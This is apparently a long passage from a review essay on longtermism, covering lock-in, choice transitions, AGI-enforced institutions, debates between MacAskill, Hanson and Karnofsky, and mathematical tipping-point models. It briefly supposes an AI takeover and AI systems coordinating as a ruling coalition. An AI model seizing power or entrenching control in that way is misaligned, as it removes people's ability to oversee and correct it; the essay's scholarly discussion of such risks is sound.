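The second and third chances depend on the earlier failures, so estimating them separately would be a mistake. Whatever prevented a world government might also prevent a treaty. If the cause was deep distrust between states, for instance, 0.7 could be too low for the second chance. Defence probably shifts the third chance in the opposite direction, because a world that never unites is more likely to be one where strong defences make conquest difficult.

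This is only a lower bound, because meeting one of the conditions does not guarantee success. A world government could be incompetent, or have no interest in the long run. With the figures above, there is a 0.755 chance that at least one condition holds. If competition still prevailed in a third of those cases, the total probability of that outcome would rise to about 0.5. A low bound is therefore not very reassuring in itself, since it could result from high confidence that a world government will form, even if that government then does nothing useful.

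Assadi adds a correction for the chance that humans go extinct or lose control to AI before competition has had its full effect. If that chance were 10 per cent, the bound would fall from 0.245 to about 0.22.

The formula also leaves out time. A world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a thousandth of the billion years or so that the Earth may stay habitable, and competition among its successors could shape the rest. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says anyone who multiplies these chances should stipulate that the evolutionary future is irreversible. The three conditions need a similar stipulation, or a brief spell of world government would count as a success.

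### Whether anything else could prevent it

The calculation relies on the premise that only these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi says this outright in the interview, while the paper says only that it is difficult to see how anything else could.

One gap is that competition might be weak. Hanson suggests in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* that weak selection between cultures in recent centuries has let people drift back towards the habits and attitudes of foragers. If such drift continued, neither choice nor competition would have produced the resulting future. Assadi can reply that only rich societies can sustain this drift, so it will end when growth does. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the bound depend on a forecast about population and growth that isn't in the formula.

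Competition might also lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi accepts this in the interview, and says the real focus is whether people have the chance to choose at all. That reading makes the premise much easier to defend, but the bound then includes futures that nobody would object to. If we keep the original definition and think there is a 20 per cent chance that the unchosen result would have been welcome, the bound falls from 0.245 to 0.196.

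A third possibility is that people's values survive the competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, where he separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race, in which every side would prefer a smaller arsenal and so has a reason to want an agreement. The second problem is harder and arises when some values put their holders at a disadvantage even without such waste.

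Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" implies that no such disadvantage exists. If a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible competes with an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the utilitarian can copy everything the AI does to gain resources and act differently only when using them. If everyone can do this, competition changes people's methods but leaves the balance of values roughly unchanged.

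Carlsmith describes a case where the assumption might fail. He imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something else, even for paperclips, can't do the same without destroying what they wanted to use. A treaty wouldn't help either, because the locusts want the burning itself.

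This matters for Assadi's second condition. Voluntary coordination can end a race that everyone regrets, but locusts would have no reason to join, so a coalition of the others would have to restrain them by force. That coalition would start to look like a world government, with the dangers that Bostrom described. How much restraint would be necessary depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that they do at about 80 per cent, and so expected unchecked locusts to reduce the future's value by only around a fifth.

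Assadi's premise is plausible if competition stays fierce for a very long time and wears away the values people start with. Without those assumptions, the product of the three probabilities estimates how likely humanity is to lack control, not how likely it is to reach an outcome almost no one wanted.

### The choice transition

Even people free from competition might not know how to use their freedom. Assadi sets this problem aside, noting that nobody can yet tell what an action today will mean in millions of years. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) treat foresight and coordination as parts of the same problem.

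They see history as a succession of forces. Physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to human culture, and none of this happened by design. Early culture was nearly as blind, since people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria. Humans can now plan on a modest scale, as when they eradicated smallpox. Their larger efforts, such as the framing of the American constitution or the rise of communism, have had important consequences that nobody expected.

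A choice transition would bring deliberate steering to the largest scale. *The Choice Transition* predicts one if a sufficiently powerful agent, or coalition of agents, meets three criteria:

- foresight: it understands how new forces emerge well enough to shape them
- long-term concern: it cares significantly about distant consequences
- coordination: it can carry out what it thinks would be good

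Humanity as a whole falls far short on all three, and any two achieve little without the third. The herders at the start of this section could still ruin their field even if they foresaw the damage and cared deeply about it. A well-organised world government that looked only a few years ahead would miss slow changes until they were hard to stop.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think such a transition would probably never be reversed. Older forces lost their leading role when something new and unplanned arose. A coalition that could see new forces coming would let them grow only if it approved of them, and it would also watch for changes within itself. It could still lose control to something from outside, such as an alien invasion. It could also choose to give up control, but they consider this unlikely because power is useful for almost any goal.

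Schmied, commenting on the essay, objects that this would mean controlling all competition forever, including competition between ideas in the coalition's own discussions. Learning may depend on trying many things and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wants to improve at anything leaves room for blind selection. This is a strong objection to the word "never", because even a small risk of failure accumulates over time. If the coalition had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each century, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for 100 centuries, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping it for 1,000.

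Many people with different aims could bring about a choice transition if they could foresee harmful social changes and agree to avoid them, while making most other decisions separately. The essay suggests that a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might be able to do this. Such a society might not be a singleton, since it could still have unsolved coordination problems. A choice transition is probably harder for many people than for a single decision-maker, because they must agree despite their differences and predict how their actions will interact. AI could help by negotiating on people's behalf, but it could also make things worse if AI-run companies drove out every competitor that spent money on anything besides growth.

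The essay compares the transition with the Industrial Revolution, which did not happen at a single, clear point in time. People already steer the future a little. If their influence keeps growing until it predominates, later historians might say that the transition had begun by our time. Such a gradual transition could still count as a decisive moment, since a moment in this sense can last for centuries, but it could not happen in a day. The transition could also go much faster if AI automated research.

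Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that some agent is very likely to complete a choice transition eventually, so whether it happens would be only slightly contingent. But who does the steering and what they value could easily vary. Their candidates include a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator and a coalition of AI systems.

### Whether a decisive moment needs concentrated agency

Whether concentrated agency is necessary is an interesting question only if the term means that one actor, or a few acting together, could determine the outcome. Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that people who share the same values can count as a single agency. If any group that reaches an agreement also counts as one, then every deliberate decision about the whole future comes from a single agency, whatever the world was like beforehand, and concentrated agency is necessary by definition.

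A moment could be decisive without a small group having the power to decide the outcome. Imagine that 150 countries sign a treaty dividing up space, and build machines that enforce it so well that nobody can ever withdraw. The signing would settle a great deal about the long run, even though no small group of countries could have imposed the treaty and a few refusals might have wrecked it. Power might be highly concentrated in the enforcing machines afterwards, but as a result of the signing. The ozone agreement shows that many governments can coordinate without a ruler above them. It is a modest precedent, because it dealt with one group of chemicals and depended on countries continuing to comply.

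A decisive moment might not involve any collective choice. Nothing travels faster than light, so the first settlers to reach a distant region could have a lasting advantage over everyone behind them. Suppose dozens of groups launch within the same few decades, and small differences in timing determine which group gets most of the reachable stars. The launch period would be brief, its outcome could have been different, and its effects would be enormous, even though nobody chose the final division.

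Alternatively, many actors might each be able to destroy everything while none could rule. A reader of Carlsmith's talk gave the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached. If technology could trigger it, someone with very few resources might end the future unless there were policing everywhere.

Concentrated agency isn't sufficient either. *The Choice Transition* points out that a singleton need not care about the long term, and might slowly give up control. One that did care might still decide to wait. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to adopt either of two very different ways of life. A ruler takes over the world, bans war, and announces a thousand-year public debate on which to choose. The takeover has removed the danger of war, which may be important, but both ways of life are still equally likely.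 The decisive moment for that choice comes when the debate ends, if anyone acts on the result.

Sometimes power is also less concentrated than it looks. The host of the Hear This Idea interview observes that a totalitarian regime can survive even if everybody knows it is bad, because anyone who rebels alone faces punishment. The ruler then stays in power because of a collective action problem among the subjects, and Assadi replies that one could see such a regime as a kind of evolutionary future. Similar problems can arise inside any government, since somebody has to watch the officials who enforce the rules, and somebody else has to watch the watchers. Even if a world government had ended competition between states, competition among its own officials could still transform it. To make a decision last, its ruler would need to control the people who carry it out, and later their successors.

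## What could make an outcome permanent

No ruler has managed to control their successors for very long. Dynasties end, and people give up causes that their great-grandparents died for. A common objection to trying to improve the far future is that the effects of our actions, apart from causing or preventing extinction, will eventually "wash out". MacAskill writes in a footnote to the Forethought essay on path dependence that an action's effects wash out by some date if it makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any time after that date. The effects of an action that changes who is born for the rest of history can still wash out in this sense if nobody can tell whether the change will be for the better.

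If the objection is right, hardly anything except extinction could be a decisive moment. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that nobody would take humanity's place. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter of what it would be worth if nobody could replace us. Anyone who thinks they would be worse already accepts that we can predict something about how good a distant civilisation will be.

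The same applies to an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Comparing humans with AI may be easier than comparing two human futures, such as one led by the United States and one led by China, but the difference is one of degree.

MacAskill's main reply is that history's constant change may end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that change now doesn't guarantee change later, but societies may not settle the same way. A roulette ball settles because friction uses up its energy. The weather has kept changing for billions of years because the sun keeps heating the Earth. So the argument depends on whether the things that keep disturbing societies will stop.

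He thinks they might, partly because technology could give people much more control over the future and partly because it could remove many of the accidents that upset earlier plans. He assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it would speed up progress enough that the relevant inventions would arrive within years or decades of one another. The future could then go from wide open to largely settled quite suddenly.

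### Institutions enforced by AGI

Laws change partly because the people who interpret and enforce them die or change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove this source of change, and MacAskill retells its argument in the Forethought essay. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI and wants to keep some constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then puts that AGI in charge of the army and police, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.

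It also stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places. The working systems will learn and change, so it occasionally loads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution.

Keeping several copies makes this kind of storage very reliable. Suppose each bit of a stored file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between one check and the next. With three copies and a majority vote at each check, a bit ends up wrong only if it flips in at least two copies, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which is less likely if they are all kept in one building.

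Karnofsky describes an extreme use of the same idea in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Digital people (computer simulations of human minds) could live in a virtual environment that resets whenever some key feature changes.

But preserving a file is easier than preserving what it does. An AGI that has learned nothing since the year it was created can't rule on a dispute about later inventions until somebody briefs it, and whoever does so can influence the ruling. New knowledge can also change what a concept covers. For example, an AGI ordered to protect "persons" might conclude that some computer program is one. The guardians could brief many copies separately and compare their answers, which would catch a dishonest briefing but not a change of mind that every copy shares. The argument from error correction is therefore very strong for preserving information but weaker for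 preserving how an AGI interprets it.

It also assumes that people can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. A country could do all this within its own borders without ruling the world, and the result would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also have AGI enforce a treaty between them. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty, which would take a far better understanding of the inner workings of AI systems than we have now. Assadi's treaty bots raise the same problem of trust.

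### Long lives, designed successors and edited minds

Rulers lose some control each time they hand power to children or allies, and as Karnofsky points out, a very long period contains many handovers. Digital people would not have to age or die, so a digital ruler could avoid these handovers. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a weaker effect, since it could keep Stalin alive but not copy him. Either way, long life would give rulers a selfish reason to make their power last, because they would be there to enjoy it.

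Even people who die could pass on their values exactly if they could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

A free society could also stop changing in this way without meaning to. According to an idea associated with the physicist Max Planck, science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances the same way, a society that designs its children to share its morals may stop making moral progress.

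People might edit their own minds too. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Ordinary people might face pressure to do the same with views their community thinks nobody should question. Even a small edit could last if it prevented its own reversal, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

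But technologies that let people redesign themselves could just as easily speed change up. People could try out new values faster than upbringing or evolution allows, and some would do it out of boredom. If those who stay flexible compete better, those who locked in their values early will lose influence. Self-modification can keep a ruler's values from changing, but it doesn't keep the ruler in power. MacAskill worries about it mainly where the people who do it will hold power for an extremely long time.

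### Fewer disturbances

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could. After that, no new weapon or machine could upset the balance of power. Change might slow well before then, as discoveries became harder to make. With better forecasting, rulers would also avoid many mistakes, and they could manage floods and epidemics that might have brought down an earlier government.

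Karnofsky adds that elected governments keep changing things because they are trying to improve people's lives. Once there was little left to improve, some might prefer to keep things as they were. All this assumes that the number of possible inventions is limited and that a civilisation can make most of them, though nobody knows how long that would take.

Rivalry between societies is harder to eliminate, because rivals can use new technology too. It would end if one power dominated the world as a singleton. MacAskill thinks careful reflection about the future is less likely under a dictator, who never has to listen to opposing arguments. He also thinks people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the outcome could be much worse than if an average person had taken over.

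Rivalry could also end in permanent stalemate if defence had a strong enough advantage. Castles and trenches helped defenders only until attackers developed countermeasures. At technological maturity there would be no new countermeasures to develop, so whoever had the advantage would keep it.

MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems will more likely than not have the advantage over attackers. An attacker ten light years away would see the target as it was ten years earlier and need at least another ten years to reach it. Meanwhile, the defender could move its resources at random and surround the system with dust, which would cause violent explosions if a ship hit it at close to the speed of light. The defender could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

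He expects defenders to see an attack coming well in advance, but that depends on how fast the fleet travels. At half the speed of light, it would arrive ten years after the light from its launch. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive only about five weeks after that light. Dust would be more dangerous to the faster fleet, so it probably supports the case for defence more than early warning does.

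If defenders have the advantage, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Under a rule of first come, first served, most stars would go to whoever was most powerful at the time, and in an auction the richest would have the best chance of getting them. The division could happen soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. But he adds in a footnote to the Forethought essay that secure borders alone would not be lock-in, since ideas could still spread across them.

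### Lock-in escape velocity

A group may not need any of these technologies at first. A world government might use ten secure years to gain another twenty, and those twenty to gain forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return comes when the process becomes self-sustaining, perhaps decades before anyone can build an institution that lasts a million years. He thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, because AGI may arrive before a regime that is secure today loses power.

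Whether the process works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years. The table shows its chance of surviving under three assumptions about how that risk changes afterwards.

| Risk of falling | After 1,270 years | After 1.3 million years | After 1.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 1 in 650,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
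| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each new period | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A footnote to the Forethought essay gives the general rule. If h(s) is the risk per year at time s, the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The government has some chance of lasting forever only if the total risk, summed over all future time, is finite, which requires the yearly risk to shrink faster than 1/t. If each period is twice as long as the last but carries the same 10 per cent risk, the yearly risk shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, so the government is certain to fall eventually. Shrinking slightly faster than 1/t may not be enough either, since a risk of 1/(t log t) also adds up to infinity.

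MacAskill says only that the leaders very probably keep power in each period, which fits either of the last two rows. Either way, one takeover could have a large effect on the long run, because even a 6 per cent chance of lasting more than a billion years would be enough.

The leaders would also have to want their power to last. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, including Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Even rulers with milder aims might hold on to power to stop someone worse from taking it.

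Karnofsky adds that a society that decides against lock-in can always reconsider, while one that chooses it may never be able to. If each generation had even a small chance of choosing lock-in, it would therefore be likely to happen eventually. A constitution that made the choice harder could delay lock-in, but only for as long as the constitution itself lasted.

MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century depends on this chain of reasoning. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. He also thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth, which would probably concentrate power in one country or alliance. His estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, so someone who accepts the AI forecasts but doubts that anyone could keep power long enough should choose a much lower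 figure.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He thinks the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or competition might slowly make the fittest values the most common.

He denies that immortality would lead to a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. He also denies that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and unmaintained software gradually stops working.

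These examples show that immortality isn't enough to make an outcome permanent, but they are weaker evidence against institutions that AGI enforces. Such an institution could reload a stored AGI to check whether it had strayed from its founders' intentions, which no firm can do with its founders. Software usually decays because the systems around it change, while the stored file stays the same. Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module, protected from everything else it learned, but storing the whole system makes such a module unnecessary. But if changing surroundings can make a perfectly preserved program useless, an institution needs more than error correction. It has to survive until its surroundings become stable too, which is why escape velocity matters so much to MacAskill's argument.

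Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer. Many immortal powers could coexist, and rivalry among them could keep changing the world. Karnofsky had replied to an earlier version of this criticism on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He suggested three ways military competition could end. The first developer of AI that automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers might negotiate a division of the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove easy to defend. Hanson is sceptical of a sudden leap by one AI, but the other two possibilities don't require it.

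Karnofsky also points out that endless competition could have a predictable result. Hanson himself expects population to grow until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. If he's right, much of the uncertainty about the long run disappears even though nobody takes over.

The third possibility he describes is a world that stays open, perhaps because people take deliberate steps to keep it diverse. If all three outcomes are possible now and events this century determine which one happens, he argues, creating the open world could be the most important event of all. That holds only if the openness lasts, because if people in a later century could still choose lock-in, this century's events would have settled much less.

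Hanson adds that no power on Earth could rule unchallenged forever, because he expects it to meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This rules out literal permanence, but MacAskill requires only that an effect last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and a billion years could easily meet that standard. The aliens also might not be able to dislodge that power if star systems are easier to defend than to attack.

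Hanson's last objection is to the remedy MacAskill's book favours, a "long reflection" of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Somebody would have to restrain competition in the meantime. Hanson warns that a central body strong enough to do this could fix values itself, and guesses that values would converge much faster under it than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson is right that this doesn't solve the problem, since people who dislike disagreement could take control of an institution designed to preserve it.

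### Whether outcomes are all or nothing

Lasting changes short of catastrophe would matter little if every surviving civilisation ended up about equally good. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the main defence of this rule is an assumption they call Dichotomy, which is that possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth very little and one worth a great deal, and that nothing we do can move the future in between.

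They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one wastes one's resources, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if one takes the action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action adds

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The term (P₁ − P₀)K₀ is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term P₁(K₁ − K₀) is its trajectory impact, which comes from making surviving futures better or worse.

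In one of their examples, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If K₀ is 100, the government's impact is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Expected value falls from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4 per cent. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the 1 per cent counts.

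The result depends on the danger lasting one century and the loss lasting forever. If the bioweapons also posed a 1 per cent risk in every later century, the cumulative risk would pass 5 per cent in the sixth. A government that permanently eliminated this risk would then be the better choice for a civilisation with a very long future.

Maxipok is also only a rule of thumb, so one bad recommendation doesn't refute it. It may still be right more often than its alternatives, and countries that disagree about values can agree to prevent extinction more easily than they can agree on which values should last.

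Bostrom believes something like Dichotomy because he thinks many sufficiently good civilisations might converge on the best course over time. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded.

Extreme wealth might make people more generous. Someone who owns a galaxy gains almost nothing from another luxury, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest. But they might have a mistaken idea of what is good and spend it all on temples to their god. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible.

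Another defence is that value has an upper limit. A world with a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, little suffering and a thriving natural environment may seem nearly as good as a future could be. If so, most surviving civilisations might come close to the limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. Bad futures could therefore differ enormously in value, and making a terrible one less terrible could be extremely valuable even if it remained far worse than the good futures.

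The third defence depends on the best use of resources being vastly better than almost any other likely use. If it is, only a civilisation that found and chose that use would have a future worth much. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that the best experiences far surpass ordinary ones. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too.

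Different groups may control different parts of space, even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the others. Suppose one group puts its resources to the best use and gets 30 per cent of the stars, while the other groups produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. Raising that group's share to 31 per cent adds one percentage point of the maximum, while reducing extinction risk by one percentage point adds only 0.3 points.

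The argument is strongest if only a few groups divide the stars. If thousands of independent groups did, their differences would largely average out, and nearly every future without extinction would have a similar total value. Preventing extinction before the division would then matter most. But a single decision could still affect all the groups, such as a decision about who may claim stars or what rights digital people have.

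MacAskill and Assadi also think uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a more even one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. This argument may not hold if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, since those cases would then dominate the average. They reply that the same reasoning would let ever more extreme theories dominate, however unlikely they are.

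The case against strict Dichotomy is convincing, but a weaker version of Dichotomy could still support Maxipok in practice. If most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, they would count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already covers. Nobody has good evidence about how many are that bad.

Without Dichotomy, an event such as a treaty dividing up the stars could be decisive even if none of its possible results was a catastrophe. Several partial lock-ins, decades or centuries apart, might also together settle much of the future's value, without any single one settling most of it.

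### Delaying or improving lock-in

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends working on any issue where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Such work includes postponing lock-in and improving what it would make permanent.

Putting an expiry date on major decisions could postpone a permanent outcome. MacAskill recommends this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. In a society where AI systems think much faster than people, decisions could expire after a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed number of years.

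Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But running satellites didn't give any member the power to ignore the deadline. A government that controlled AGI for 19 years might use that time to make sure it never had to give up power, so an expiry date would work only if someone could enforce it against that government.

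Governments could also delay claims on space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. MacAskill suggests bans, a requirement for several countries to approve each claim, or an agreement that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Most governments don't take rapid expansion into space seriously, which makes a large treaty unlikely for now but may make small measures easier to pass. For example, a new space law could include a clause that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

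Slowing AI progress could postpone many of these decisions at once. The fear is that AI systems will begin doing the research that improves them, causing an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress. Slowing down would be difficult because each country has a reason to speed up if it thinks its rival will, and because software research is hard to regulate. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because leaders who are already powerful have a lot to lose from sudden upheaval, and because each side's spies would probably notice if the other broke a deal. A country with a secure lead could also slow down on its own without being overtaken. However, that lead might let it dominate the world, so he prefers plans that divide power within the leading country or among several democracies.

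If delay fails, people can still try to improve the result. MacAskill thinks whoever builds superintelligence might become something like a world government, simply because they would have to decide whose instructions it followed. Rules for that project, such as limits on what its board could order, might therefore matter long after the project ended. He and Assadi also recommend holding more public debate about values before any lock-in and keeping potential dictators from helping to design lasting institutions.

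Hanson's warning about central power applies more to a centuries-long ban on settling the stars, which would need an authority strong enough to stop anyone who tried, than to an expiry clause in a treaty, which creates no new authority. Delay also reduces the future's expected value if humanity remains in danger while it deliberates. With a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, waiting ten years would lose about 1 per cent of that value, so waiting would be worthwhile only if it improved the eventual decision by more than that.

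## Mathematical models of sudden change in complex systems

MacAskill's roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before settling in one slot, is an informal model of how a changing system can reach a lasting state. Physicists, biologists, sociologists and economists have built more exact models of sudden change, some simple enough to work through by hand. The models differ on whether a single event can transform a whole system, and on what conditions must already hold for that to happen.

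### Tipping points

A basic model of tipping has one quantity, x, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = a + x − x³

where x is the state of the system and a is an outside pressure on it. In a shallow lake, x could be how murky the water is, and a could be how much fertiliser washes in. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* treats shallow lakes as the classic case. As nutrients build up, a clear lake full of plants can suddenly become a murky one full of algae.

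When a is 0, the system has two resting states, x = −1 (clear) and x = 1 (murky). It could also balance at x = 0, but the slightest disturbance would send it to one side or the other. If the lake starts clear and a rises slowly, the clear state shifts a little, to about −0.79 when a reaches 0.3, while the balancing point moves down towards it. They meet at a = 2/√27, or about 0.385, and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold. The lake then moves to the only state left, the murky one, which is now at about 1.15.

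Cutting the fertiliser back slightly doesn't clear the lake, because the murky state survives until *a* falls below −0.385. This is hysteresis, in which a shift persists after the push that caused it is undone. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) studies a version of the same model and notes its relevance to parts of the climate that might tip. Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse, but the change is permanent only if something prevents *a* from being pushed far enough the other way.

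In the model, a single event is a shock that changes x directly, such as a storm that stirs up mud. The table shows how large an upward shock has to be to tip a clear lake, and how long the lake takes to recover 63 per cent of the way from a small disturbance.

| Pressure (a) | Smallest shock that tips the lake | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

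One event can therefore transform this system, and the earlier pressure determines how big the event has to be. But if a was already on its way to 0.4, the lake would have turned murky anyway, and the shock only triggered the change sooner. The shock makes a lasting difference if the pressure would have stopped short of the fold. Even then, if storms of every size keep coming, one will eventually be large enough to turn the lake murky. The most decisive shock would be a rare one that struck a vulnerable lake just before the lake became safer.

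The visible change can also lag far behind its cause. If a rises from 0.38 to 0.386, just past the fold, x stays near the old clear state for about 60 units of time and then crosses to the murky one in about five. Lowering a to 0.3 during most of that wait would still keep the lake clear. The point of no return comes long after the pressure passes the fold, but before most of the visible change.

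### Early-warning signals

The longer recovery times in the table could serve as a warning that a fold is near. Near a fold, a system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, which researchers call critical slowing down. The effects of successive disturbances then accumulate, so the variance of x rises and each measurement becomes more strongly correlated with the one before. In the model lake, moving from a = 0 to a = 0.38 makes the variance about ten times as large. With one measurement per unit of time, the correlation between successive measurements rises from about 0.14 to 0.83.

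*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that the same warning signals might appear before critical thresholds in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. If so, people could tell that a system was close to a sudden change without understanding how it worked. Experiments on yeast, bacteria and a whole lake have found the expected signals. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reported that the signals in the lake appeared more than a year before its food web finished changing.

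Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that these successes came mostly from systems that researchers already believed to have a fold. Other systems can change just as abruptly without such warning. In one model of a prey population, the variance falls as the population approaches extinction. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes another kind of tipping, in which a large random fluctuation throws a system out of a state that is still stable, so critical slowing down need not occur beforehand. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) warns of false alarms, in which a system shows signs that mimic critical slowing down when no tipping point is near.

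Even a system with an ordinary fold may tip with little warning, because people often measure a mixture of the quantity that is about to tip and others that are not. If people measured only the quantity that is about to tip, an alarm set to sound when the variance had risen by half would sound with 44 per cent of the distance to the fold left. If that quantity contributed only a tenth of the variance at the start, the formula that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive implies that the alarm would sound with just 3 per cent left.

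Honeybee colonies can collapse abruptly, so they provide a practical test of early warning signals. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found that standard models of a colony do slow down before it collapses, but that detecting this takes longer and more frequent records than people usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the signals appeared but barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports that the signals have also proved difficult to use in lakes outside experiments.

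For civilisation as a whole, nobody knows which quantity to measure, and there are no other civilisations to compare it with. A lack of warning signs is therefore very weak evidence that no tipping point is near.

### Crowds and thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied sudden change in groups of people who watch one another. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

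Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expects newspapers to describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

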